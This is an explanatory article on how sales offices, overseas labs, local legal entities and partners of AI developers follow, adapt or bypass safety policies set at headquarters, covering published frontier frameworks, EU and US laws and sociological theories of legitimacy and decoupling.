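# How regional units of AI developers follow, adapt or bypass safety policies set at headquarters

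## Regional units of AI developers and the policies they are given

The headquarters of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) usually writes the rules for testing, releasing, protecting and selling it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its headquarters in San Francisco. Much of the work that such rules govern happens elsewhere, such as in a sales office in New Delhi, a laboratory in London, a registered company in Dublin, or a data centre that belongs to somebody else. A regional unit is a part of a company that is based outside headquarters and answers to it. A central safety policy is a rule that headquarters sets for the whole company on the testing, release, security or permitted use of AI. Regional units may carry out such a policy, change it or get round it. Multinational companies in other industries faced this problem long before AI developers did.

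Four kinds of policy matter most here. In pre-release review, people outside the product team examine a model or product before its public release. Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at hacking, at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or withhold a model. Security rules govern who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computers can run) and how data centres protect them. Use restrictions set out what customers may not do with the product. The kind of unit largely determines which of these policies its staff deal with. Capability thresholds, for example, matter a great deal to people who train or test models and hardly at all to people who sell subscriptions.

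### Kinds of unit

The most common kind of regional unit is the country sales subsidiary. India is OpenAI's second-largest market after the United States, and in June 2026 the company named its first managing director there, Prabhjeet Singh, who had run Uber in India and South Asia. According to Arora (2026), in *OpenAI makes a big India bet, hires former Uber India chief*, his job is to win more ChatGPT users and business customers, form partnerships, deal with regulators and manage daily operations. Singh reports to Kiran Mani, the managing director for Asia-Pacific. Mani reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI taps JioStar CEO Kiran Mani to lead Asia Pacific operations*. Subsidiaries in other countries have similar roles. When OpenAI set one up in South Korea, Kwon told journalists that the local team would support users, customers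 and partners, according to Verdict's *OpenAI to establish office in South Korea*.

None of these duties gives a country office the power to test a model or approve its release. For the office, pre-release review is mostly a date that other people set. The office does control the customer relationship, which determines whether use restrictions work. It decides which firms to court, what to promise them, and what to tell headquarters about their plans.

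Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a 2023 policy paper for Indian readers, describes how the company's leaders appoint "Responsible AI Champions" in product, engineering and sales teams to spot problems and advise colleagues. Staff must also report any project whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A central office then reviews the project and can add requirements or turn it down. For example, it refused to let a Californian police department use facial recognition on body-worn cameras. The system's weakness is that it depends heavily on people with a sale to close to recognise a project as sensitive and report it.

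Overseas research laboratories are a very different sort of unit because their staff handle unreleased models, which brings them under security rules from the first day. They may also run the tests that show whether a model has passed a capability threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. It had about 30 researchers there at the time and promised that they would "own key components" of its most advanced model development, including work on evaluation and on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Owning evaluation work does not in itself give a team a veto over release, so London researchers who find that a model is dangerous may still have to send the finding to San Francisco for a decision.

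A third kind of regional unit is a company that the developer registers in a particular country, mainly to sign contracts and answer to the authorities there. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a ChatGPT user in Dublin has a contract with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, while a user in Belfast has one with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a Delaware company. Both contracts include OpenAI's usage policies, its central rules on how people may use its products, so a local entity of this kind has the same use restrictions, word for word.

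A regional unit in Ireland is supervised by a regulator as well as by its headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and is the lead authority for many technology companies with European headquarters in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from its formal inquiries, through which the commission tries to influence the design of AI products before they reach the European market. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* states that the commission dealt with companies over roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025.

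Regulators' formal powers are harder to ignore, and can stop a product that has passed every review at headquarters. In February 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that answers to it for the social network X, over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with the AI model Grok. The inquiry concerns the Irish company's own duties under the GDPR, wherever the engineers who built the image feature were based. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had stopped training AI models on information gathered by its Grok Bot agent, after a request from the same regulator, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. Euronews (2025) reported that the regulator had ordered Meta to halt its AI tool in 2024.

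The last arrangement is a partnership, which often looks like a regional unit from outside, although the partner is not part of the developer. Some partners are governments. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula. Other partners are resellers, such as Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers through the Azure OpenAI Service. Others supply buildings and power. Outlook Business' *OpenAI for India* reports that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, is to provide OpenAI with 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity and possibly up to a gigawatt later.

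Job descriptions, contracts and programme pages suggest a division of powers roughly like the following, though companies will differ in the details.

| | Testing | Release | Sales | Customer use | Central policies that matter most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country sales subsidiary | Little; passes on local problems | Waits for headquarters, then handles the local launch | Runs them | Screens customers and reports risky plans | Pre-release review, use restrictions |
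| Overseas laboratory | Builds and evaluates models | Supplies evidence; someone else usually decides | None | None | Capability thresholds, pre-release review, security rules |
| Local legal entity | Documents risks for the regulator | May have to delay or withdraw a product in its territory | Signs the contracts | Enforces the terms | Use restrictions, alongside host-country law |
| Partner | May test a local version | Decides when to offer the service to its own users | May resell | Applies its own rules as well as the developer's | Security rules and use restrictions, as far as the contract carries them |

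One city can have several regional units. London has OpenAI's research hub and, since 2026, a managing director for the UK, Ireland and Northern Europe whose job is to build relationships with customers and partners, according to ITPro's *The UK has the talent, ambition, and entrepreneurial energy*. The two groups may share an office, but their work exposes them to different policies, and they quite possibly hear about those policies from different managers. A statement such as "the London office followed the policy" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which people it refers to.

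### Test market, deciding unit and partner

Reports about AI in a given country tend to run together three separate roles that the country can play.

A country can be a test market, where a company releases a product before offering it elsewhere. Companies do this for many reasons, and headquarters may make the whole decision. Microsoft ran an early trial of its Bing chatbot in India, but that does not establish that anyone in its Indian offices chose to run it there. If headquarters staff skipped a review before a trial in India, headquarters is responsible for the failure.

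The country may also have a deciding unit, whose staff had a real choice between following a central policy and doing something else. A regional unit can be said to have followed, adapted or bypassed the policy only if its staff had this choice. Identifying the deciding unit requires knowing who could switch the product on, who signed the contract and who knew that a review was pending, details that news stories often lack.

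A country can also host a partner that the policy does not fully bind. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out rules for local versions. Its "red-line principles" apply to every deployment and rule out uses such as mass surveillance. Its further promises cover only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of these products but not the balance of facts, and they must tell users when they leave something out for legal reasons. A government or company that builds its own service on the same model is not bound by these further promises unless its contract repeats them.

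The United Arab Emirates shows that a single case can be hard to classify. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing Semafor, describes work on a version of ChatGPT in the local dialect, with content limits that match Emirati law. According to a single unnamed person involved, one goal was for it to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. If that is right, the demand comes from the partner's side, and OpenAI does the extra training that would satisfy it. A regional unit might do no more than arrange meetings.

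### What a unit can do with a policy

Suppose a developer in California has a forty-person office in another country, and that office has promised the education ministry that a new tutoring assistant will be ready when schools open on 1 September. In July, headquarters tells all its offices to wait until a safety review is complete, which may take until October.

A regional office that waits for the review adopts the central policy, meaning that it carries out the policy as written. Its staff may still think the review is pointless and wait only because headquarters controls the switch.

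Internalisation goes beyond compliance because the unit's staff also value the policy for its own sake. The assistant is off on 1 September in either case, so the difference appears only once the office has some room to act unseen. Suppose that in August a teacher who has seen a demonstration mentions that the assistant gave a distressed pupil bad advice. An office that has internalised the policy reports this to the reviewers, though doing so will probably lengthen the delay, while an office that merely complies may not report it because nobody asked.

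An office adapts a policy when it changes how the policy is applied locally, with headquarters' permission or knowledge. The office might ask to start in twenty schools, with a teacher present and open-ended chat turned off, and headquarters might agree. Adaptation can also make a policy stricter. If the reviewers test only in English, the office could ask them to test in the pupils' language too.

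Bypass means acting against the policy without permission. The office could do this openly, by telling headquarters that the ministry cannot wait and launching anyway. It could also do it secretly, for example by giving the ministry a few thousand accounts meant for internal demonstrations and recording them as training. A change of any size is bypass if headquarters has not agreed to it, so a launch in one school can be bypass even though an approved launch in twenty is adaptation. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when the office emails its plan to headquarters, gets no reply and goes ahead. Headquarters was told but never agreed, and the two sides will probably remember the exchange differently.

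The country manager in this story could be tempted even if she is neither careless nor greedy, because she answers to two sets of expectations. The ministry, the schools and the local press think a reliable company keeps its word to a government, while headquarters thinks a responsible company does not release a product before its review. Researchers who study multinational companies use the term institutional duality for a regional unit's position between the expectations of its host country and those of its parent company. This position adds to ordinary sales pressure. A salesperson in California feels that pressure too, but her customers and bosses at least share a country, its laws and many ideas about proper conduct. Abroad, an act that earns the manager respect on one side may lose her respect on the other.

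The host country can also be more cautious than headquarters. If headquarters clears an assistant for release and the local data protection authority then objects, a regional office that wants to cooperate with the authority has to ask headquarters to delay the release.

Some conflicts of this kind have a technical solution. India's central bank has long required financial companies to process and store data locally. In late 2026, OpenAI began processing data from Indian business software inside the country, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI hires Pragya Misra to lead India, South Asia business development*. Its Indian sales staff therefore no longer have to choose between the bank's rule and the company's standard way of running its service. There is no such solution when a safety review ends in October and the school year starts in September.

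### Sources of evidence

Direct evidence of how regional units apply central safety policies is scarce. It would require a record of every occasion on which a policy applied and what each unit then did. Most of the evidence available to outsiders is indirect. Developers publish policies and contracts, which establish the rules. Regulators publish findings about particular local companies, and journalists and former employees report individual episodes. There is much more evidence outside AI, including surveys of multinational subsidiaries, experiments on how people behave under monitoring, accident investigations, and enforcement cases against companies whose foreign offices broke the rules. These show how regional units behave when examined closely, but the rules in question are often about bribery or industrial safety, so applying the results to AI requires an argument.

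Evidence is scarce for several reasons, including secrecy. Companies keep internal the records that would show how regional units apply the policies, such as review requests, waivers and access logs. Even when a company publishes a count, it may not publish the total needed to interpret it. Microsoft counted more than 600 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2019 and May 2023, almost 150 of them in the last eleven months of that period. That figure covers the whole company and includes only projects that staff reported, so readers cannot work out from it how many projects staff should have reported, or from which countries.

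Regulators assess whether companies comply with the law, rather than with their own policies. The Irish inquiry into X will determine whether a local company met its duties under European law. A company can meet those duties while ignoring its parent's safety policy, or follow the policy and still break the law. A well-hidden bypass also leaves the same paperwork as adoption of the policy. The episodes that become public are those that somebody leaked or that went visibly wrong, and uneventful compliance is rarely reported.

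Many of the units are also new. OpenAI made its first hire in India in April 2024 and opened its Delhi office in August 2025. Even a complete internal record of how that office has treated central safety policies would cover less than three years, and the office had no managing director for most of that time.

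## What published safety policies say about regional units

Published policies are the easiest evidence for an outsider to obtain. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have each published a framework for severe risks, which explains how the company tests its most capable models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and what it does when it finds them. The Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks contain very little about what a country office may decide, and rather more about who has authority over it.

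### Who decides, who checks and who can report

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's capability thresholds, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When the governance framework came out in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Microsoft also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, which contains its own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

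| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entities covered | The company as a whole; no subsidiary named | OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law, OpenAI Ireland Limited for the EU Code of Practice | The company as a whole; the governance rules name no subsidiary |
| Who may grant exceptions | No waiver procedure; executive officers or their delegates decide on deployment | No waiver procedure; company leaders decide on deployment | No waiver procedure; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy |
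| Who checks compliance | Internal audit, with board oversight | Legal and compliance reviews, and an assessment at least every 12 months | Internal reviews, and a roughly yearly outside review of procedure |
| How an employee abroad reports a breach | Through the same channels as everyone else, anonymously if preferred | By escalating a safety incident; no separate channel for breaches of the framework | To the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer, anonymously if preferred |
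| What may vary by country | Handling of risks that depend on local laws and norms | The legal entity responsible; the language and tone of products | Legal duties, which separate documents cover |

The row on exceptions matters most to a regional unit, because an office that wants to adapt a policy openly needs someone's approval. None of the three companies describes a procedure for granting a local waiver. Instead, they describe senior people making a single decision about a model that applies everywhere. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates approve or reject a recommendation to deploy. The framework doesn't bar delegates from working outside headquarters, but it gives no indication that any do. At OpenAI, a committee of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision, as OpenAI explained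 when it revised the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's policy allows a little more flexibility. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can make judgement calls about what it means. The company also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and promises either to keep its practices in line with them or to track and report noteworthy departures. If an overseas laboratory ran a safeguard differently for a month, the company would therefore not necessarily be in breach, provided somebody told headquarters. The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships. This is probably the part of the policy most likely to affect a country sales office, although Anthropic does not define "major" and the officer may never see an office's smaller deals.

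All three companies check compliance centrally. Microsoft relies on independent internal audit and OpenAI on its lawyers and compliance staff. Anthropic adds an outside reviewer, who assesses whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether the results were good. Alongside its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic also lists a goal of collecting logs of all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. Such a system would reach much further into an overseas laboratory than these checks and would not depend on local staff being willing to report their colleagues.

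On paper, an employee in Seoul or Dublin can report a breach as easily as one in California, and Microsoft and Anthropic both promise to protect people who do so from retaliation. Neither framework covers the difficulties of reporting from a small, distant office, where an anonymous report may identify its author because only a few people could have written it. Anthropic (2026) says that in February 2026 it introduced a way for staff to ask informally whether something could be a violation. This might help employees who work far from the people who wrote the policy and are unsure what they meant.

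Employees have to know the current rule to report a breach. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were small, but an office that trained its staff in March had taught them a version that was out of date by summer.

Microsoft is the most explicit of the three about regional differences, mainly to exclude them from its framework. The framework covers capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Microsoft leaves risks that depend on culture or on regional laws and norms to its broader AI governance programme and to whoever builds the model into a product.

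Microsoft runs its first round of frontier tests on a model it has fine-tuned (trained further on new data) if the extra training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Where it does not know how much computation went into another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3.3 × 10^24. Teaching an existing model a dialect or a national curriculum would normally take far less computation. A regional version could therefore behave quite differently from the original without triggering a new frontier assessment, leaving the broader programme to catch any problem.

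Regional rules can also influence policy set at headquarters. According to Microsoft's change log, the 2026 revision of its framework followed new rules in the EU, California and New York, and added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities the company tracks. The revised framework applies to the whole company, so EU rules have helped shape a policy that engineers in Hyderabad must follow.

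Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, covers severe risks from the most capable models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in only one language would normally fall under other policies at both companies. Meta said that it tested its Muse Spark model under its updated framework before releasing it in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Google added a governance section in April, but an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the section thin and found that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

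### What a country version of ChatGPT may change

OpenAI's localisation policy deals with local variation much more directly. It builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which gives every rule a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and outside developers cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. They can override the defaults, some of which are firmer than others. A model should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, but it may adjust its tone and style, which rank as guidelines, to suit the context.

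These levels determine what a country version of ChatGPT may change. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that localisation of its own consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A country version can therefore speak with a local accent or follow Estonian lesson plans, but it cannot present a disputed border as settled just because a ministry wants it to.

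The exception for legal compliance could be large, since governments write the laws. In February 2026 OpenAI attached conditions to it. In each response where ChatGPT leaves something out for legal reasons, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also point out anything OpenAI has added. A student who asked about a banned party would see that the answer was incomplete and could look elsewhere.

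OpenAI's red-line principles, which also apply to government projects under OpenAI for Countries, prohibit anyone from using its models for severe harms, including mass surveillance, violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and persecution. They also prohibit targeted or large-scale exclusion and manipulation, and uses that undermine human autonomy or erode people's participation in civic life. The principles commit OpenAI to protecting individuals' privacy.

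OpenAI makes extra promises for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. These include limits on localisation, notices about omissions, and easy access to trustworthy information that matters for safety. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that set up a conversation, to deliberately compromise objectivity in these products.

Suppose a government wants a chatbot that defends its economic policy. Building this into the national version of ChatGPT would conflict with OpenAI's promise about objectivity. The government could instead build its own chatbot on OpenAI's models, where that promise does not apply and developers may steer a model's point of view within OpenAI's safety limits. The red lines would still forbid large-scale manipulation, but the localisation policy does not specify who decides whether a persuasive official chatbot counts as such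 manipulation.

Regional staff may well influence such a decision even if they don't make it. Headquarters depends on people who know the country to tell it whether a statute requires an omission or an official has merely asked for one. A local lawyer who reads the statute broadly widens the legal exception, and few people in San Francisco could correct her. Country staff can also openly try to change the rules. Anyone at OpenAI may comment on the Model Spec or propose amendments, which a group from several departments must approve.

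Outsiders will find it hard to identify breaches of the localisation policy because, as OpenAI admits, its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the Spec or teach unintended behaviour. If the Estonian version of ChatGPT gave a slanted answer about history, a user could not tell whether a local team had asked for the slant or it had arisen by accident in training.

### What Microsoft told the OECD

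Developers can also describe their governance through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of a G7 agreement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes strong central oversight. The company's Office of Responsible AI receives the reports of sensitive uses and decides which uses to restrict. A central team of specialists, independent of the product groups, attacks the highest-risk systems before release to find their weaknesses.

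Most testing happens outside Microsoft's central team. If Microsoft has not classed a product as high-risk, the teams that develop it generally test it, and their work is then reviewed before launch. For a team abroad, classification therefore determines whether anyone from the central team examines its product.

Microsoft also conceded that AI models work in more languages than the standard tests cover. Outside experts have helped it translate and localise its evaluations. The gap still matters to regional units because their products are more likely to use the languages that the tests leave out. A team could complete every test that headquarters asked for and still know little about how its product behaves in a language such as Marathi.

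### What the law adds

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may be embarrassed and lose some customers, but several laws now attach legal consequences to a developer's own safety framework. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, they must keep the commitments in their frameworks or face financial penalties.

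The penalties apply most directly to the document a company writes to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI similarly divides its documents, using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. If an overseas laboratory ignored one of these more ambitious commitments, its parent might not be liable under the California law.

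*SB 53* also forbids developers from silencing or retaliating against a defined group of employees who disclose dangers. It is much less certain how far this California law could help employees of a subsidiary in London or Tokyo.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and following a Code of Practice is one way to fulfil them. A developer that signs the Code must write and implement a safety framework, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The Code encourages signatories to explain the framework clearly to their staff but does not require it. A subsidiary could therefore be responsible for implementing a framework that most of its employees have never seen.

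OpenAI Ireland Limited signs the contracts with OpenAI's users in the EU and is the provider of its most capable models there. It is responsible for compliance with the Code, and its directors oversee severe risks for European purposes. The directors receive material changes to the framework, but only the Safety Advisory Group, senior safety, security and legal officers, and executive leaders may propose them. OpenAI also gives the Irish directors no explicit right to veto a change.

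The Irish company answers to a European regulator for work that people in San Francisco largely control. If the arrangement works well, its directors have a strong reason to ask difficult questions, because the legal duty is theirs, but they could equally approve whatever headquarters sends them. OpenAI commits to writing and carrying out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the European Code. Who pays when a subsidiary is at fault depends on how the law treats the corporate group.

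Anthropic also has an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland, Limited, which provides Claude.ai in the EU, according to an Anthropic report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Illinois goes further than California on verification. From 1 January 2028, its SB 315 requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the developer wrote and published a framework and actually followed it. To check properly that the framework was followed, the auditor would have to look at overseas laboratories that train or test the developer's models. The duty applies to the developer as a whole, however, so the law does not require a separate finding for each office.

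### Records of kept and broken commitments

Developers occasionally publish evidence of whether they followed their safety policies. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and listed four shortcomings. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some tests the policy specified without first amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one subject could not establish the safety margin the policy called for.

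Anthropic judged that its lapses in following its safety policy had created no more than minimal risk. It then amended the policy, including by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. This illustrates how a company can respond to a missed rule by loosening it. Headquarters can do this whenever its leaders agree, but a regional unit that found the same deadline impractical could only ask for a change or miss the deadline.

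All four shortcomings concern model testing. Anthropic does not attribute any of them to a particular office, so the review assesses only the company as a whole. OpenAI's published scores have a similar limit. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests of how closely its models follow the Model Spec, with results for each model and each section of the document. The results do not compare the models' behaviour in Estonia with their behaviour in India, or measure what staff in either country do.

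Anthropic's board hears every quarter about reports of possible breaches of the company's safety policy, including reports that turned out to be unfounded. This information comes closer to what a study of regional units would need, but even a breakdown by office would be hard to interpret. If the Tokyo office had reported nothing for a year, its staff might have followed the policy carefully, or they might not have known it well enough to notice a breach.

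## What theories of legitimacy predict

An organisation can write a rule, appoint somebody to oversee it and carry on working much as before. Since the 1970s, sociologists have tried to explain this mainly in terms of legitimacy, the judgement that a rule and its author are proper and deserve obedience. People also judge the legitimacy of organisations and their foreign branches, and a branch that loses legitimacy may lose customers, staff or its licence.

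Suppose an AI developer bans customers from using its models to identify people in footage from public places. In one country, its largest customer is the government, which buys the models for its tax office and hospitals. The interior ministry wants to search street-camera recordings for people who attended demonstrations. The developer's local office has to decide what to do about the ban.

### Rules that make an organisation look proper

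Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes when researchers kept finding that daily work departed from them. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules partly to coordinate complicated work, as the usual explanation held, but also because laws, professions and public opinion treat such rules as something any responsible organisation has. They called these shared beliefs "myths", which may be true but which people accept without checking whether the rules work.

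Safety is one of their examples. Once people expect companies to take safety seriously, a company needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid accusations of negligence. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner even if nobody enforces it. Companies also commission economic forecasts that their managers may neither read nor believe, and if a plan fails, the managers can show they followed a prudent procedure. An AI developer that bans customers from using its models for surveillance gets some of the same protection. The ban reassures lawmakers, employees and other customers as soon as headquarters announces it, before any office has turned down a sale.

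General rules can conflict with the needs of particular cases. The ban forbids a search for a missing child as well as a search for protesters, and the ministry may think that a decent supplier helps the police. Meyer and Rowan considered four responses to such conflicts and judged them all inadequate. The office could reject the ban and lose headquarters' trust, or follow it strictly and lose its largest customer. It could admit that the ban does not fit its work, which would discredit the policy. Or it could promise to comply next year, and so admit that it does not comply now.

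They argued that organisations instead turn to decoupling, in which a policy stays on paper but daily practice does not follow it. Managers leave the details to professionals they do not supervise closely, describe goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. In the surveillance case, the ministry's contract would include the ban, and an official would sign a form promising to observe it. The project would have a name such as "public safety analytics". Engineers would help connect the cameras, and nobody would ask what the searches were for.

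No one in this example has to lie. The sales director trusts the lawyer's clause, the lawyer trusts the official's signature, and headquarters trusts them both. Meyer and Rowan called this the logic of confidence and good faith. Inspection threatens that confidence because it implies distrust and might reveal problems, so they predicted that organisations of this kind try to minimise inspection by outsiders and by their own managers. Outsiders often help them do so, as a regulator would if it accepted the signed form as proof.

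The two sociologists took no position on whether decoupling is bad for society, and suggested that people might sometimes do their best work when trusted to act in good faith. This is easier to accept for schools, which supplied many of their examples, because a teacher who quietly departs from an unsuitable curriculum may help her pupils. The people in the street recordings, however, gain nothing from the office's informal arrangements.

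Decoupling should be most common where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that a car is far easier to inspect than an education. Headquarters can count a country's revenue every month, but it may see almost nothing of police searches, especially if the ministry runs the model on its own computers. The office will therefore probably follow sales targets more closely than use restrictions. This is a prediction from theory, since Meyer and Rowan argued from examples in their 1977 article and left testing to later researchers.

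### An office with two audiences

Institutional duality means that a local office needs legitimacy from two sources at once. People in the host country grant external legitimacy, which brings licences, customers and recruits. The parent and its other units grant internal legitimacy, which brings money, technology and some freedom from supervision. Kostova and Zaheer (1999) drew this distinction in *Organizational legitimacy under conditions of complexity*. They attributed the difficulty of gaining legitimacy to the variety of environments that judge a multinational, the company's complexity and the complicated process by which people come to accept it. The more the home and host countries differ in their laws and norms, the harder it is for a subsidiary to keep both kinds.

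In the surveillance case, external legitimacy depends on more than the government's approval. If the country has independent courts, a critical press and citizens who dislike face recognition, an office that refuses the ministry may gain local respect. The conflict between the two audiences is sharpest where the government can prevent other local views from mattering.

Reputations also spread between units, because people who know little about a foreign company judge it by what they have heard about its other branches. If a newspaper revealed the searches, the developer's offices in countries with strict privacy laws would suffer too. Most of that damage would fall outside the office that made the sale, so its staff have less reason than headquarters to worry about it.

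*Transnational transfer of strategic organizational practices* (Kostova, 1999) counts a parent's transfer of a practice to a foreign unit as successful only if the practice becomes institutionalised there. This requires staff to internalise the practice as well as comply with it, so a signed form would not be enough. Kostova proposed that success depends on conditions in the country, in the organisation and in the relationship between the people at the receiving unit and the parent. An office could resist the ban because its staff regard street surveillance as ordinary policing, because it has never turned down a customer on principle, or because its managers distrust headquarters. Kostova and Roth later examined such influences in a survey of one multinational's subsidiaries.

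### Five responses to pressure

Christine Oliver, a management scholar, thought that institutional theorists had made organisations look too passive. In *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), she listed five responses to outside pressure, from most compliant to most resistant: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation.

The office acquiesces in the ban if it turns the ministry down. It compromises if it asks headquarters to allow searches for missing children under a court order, and this adapts the policy if headquarters agrees. Avoidance includes concealment and keeping work away from inspectors, so the office avoids the ban if it takes the signed form and asks no questions. It defies the ban if it tells headquarters that local law decides what the police may do and then makes the sale.

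Manipulation means trying to change the rule or win over the people who make it. The country manager might invite the developer's chief executive to meet the minister, then propose to headquarters that "surveillance" should not include searches by a lawful police force. If headquarters agreed, the searches could begin without breaking any rule, and an auditor would find that the office had complied with the policy.

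These labels describe the office's behaviour towards headquarters, but an office that acquiesces in the ban is defying the ministry. Oliver wrote about whole organisations under outside pressure. A regional office faces pressure from both headquarters and the ministry, and it cannot acquiesce to both when their demands conflict.

She expected an organisation to resist more when several parties make incompatible demands on it, when it depends little on the party making the demand, and when the rule conflicts with its goals or removes decisions it cares about. She expected it to comply more when the rule brings it standing or money and when the law enforces the rule. In the surveillance case, most of these conditions point towards resistance, but the effect of dependence varies with where the model runs. If it runs on headquarters' servers, the office has nothing to sell without headquarters'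 consent, but headquarters loses most of this power if the ministry has its own copy.

### When staff follow the rule and it still fails

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished policy–practice decoupling, the gap between a rule and what people do, from means–ends decoupling, the gap between what people do and what the rule is for. In a case of means–ends decoupling, an office could enforce the ban carefully and the police could still track down the protesters. They argued that researchers had concentrated on policy–practice decoupling and missed means–ends decoupling, which is more common and consequential. Demands for accountability have pushed organisations to do what their policies prescribe, even where it is hard to tell whether the prescribed activity works.

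In the surveillance case, the office might block every request to identify a face, but the police could still use the developer's ordinary document tools to turn informants' reports and phone records into a list of people to arrest. This would not break the ban, because the ban concerns footage.

Bromley and Powell expected organisations in this position to keep adding internal structure, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their main goals. The office might introduce a longer form for government customers, then a committee to read the forms, while the staff who knew the police best spent their time on paperwork. A developer that keeps revising its policy, as Anthropic did with five versions between February and July 2026, may fit this description, or it may be learning quickly.

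*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a systematic review, describes how an organisation can faithfully carry out a research policy and still not achieve the policy's goals. An overseas laboratory could run every test for dangerous capabilities that headquarters prescribed and miss a capability that none of the tests covered.

This gives headquarters a dilemma over how to word a rule. Frank Wijen, writing about environmental and social standards in 2014, argued that rigid rules help to secure compliance but can hinder the standard's purpose because they leave little room for local judgement. A ban on matching faces, for example, is easy to check but also easy to get round. A ban on helping a state to persecute people is much closer to the purpose, but it requires the country office to judge who is being persecuted while its largest customer is watching.

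*Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn's (2014) reply to Wijen, questioned whether this line of work still belonged to the theory it came from. The question was fair. Legitimacy can help explain why the developer adopted the ban and why the office enforces it, but whether the ban protects protesters depends on what the police can do without it.

### Having a say in the policy

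For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the American psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed some of them again a year later. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to report obeying the law, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of punishment. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. People cared about having a chance to put their case, and about whether officials were neutral, treated them with respect and seemed to be trying to do the right thing. Many could accept a decision that went against them if they thought officials had reached it fairly.

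If headquarters emailed the surveillance ban to every office on a Friday, to take effect on Monday, Tyler's account predicts that offices might comply, but mainly where headquarters could see it. Country staff would be more likely to follow the same ban when nobody was checking if headquarters had first asked them which police uses they expected, published its reasons and answered their objections. OpenAI's invitation to all employees to comment on its Model Spec should therefore improve compliance abroad only if staff there believe that somebody reads their comments.

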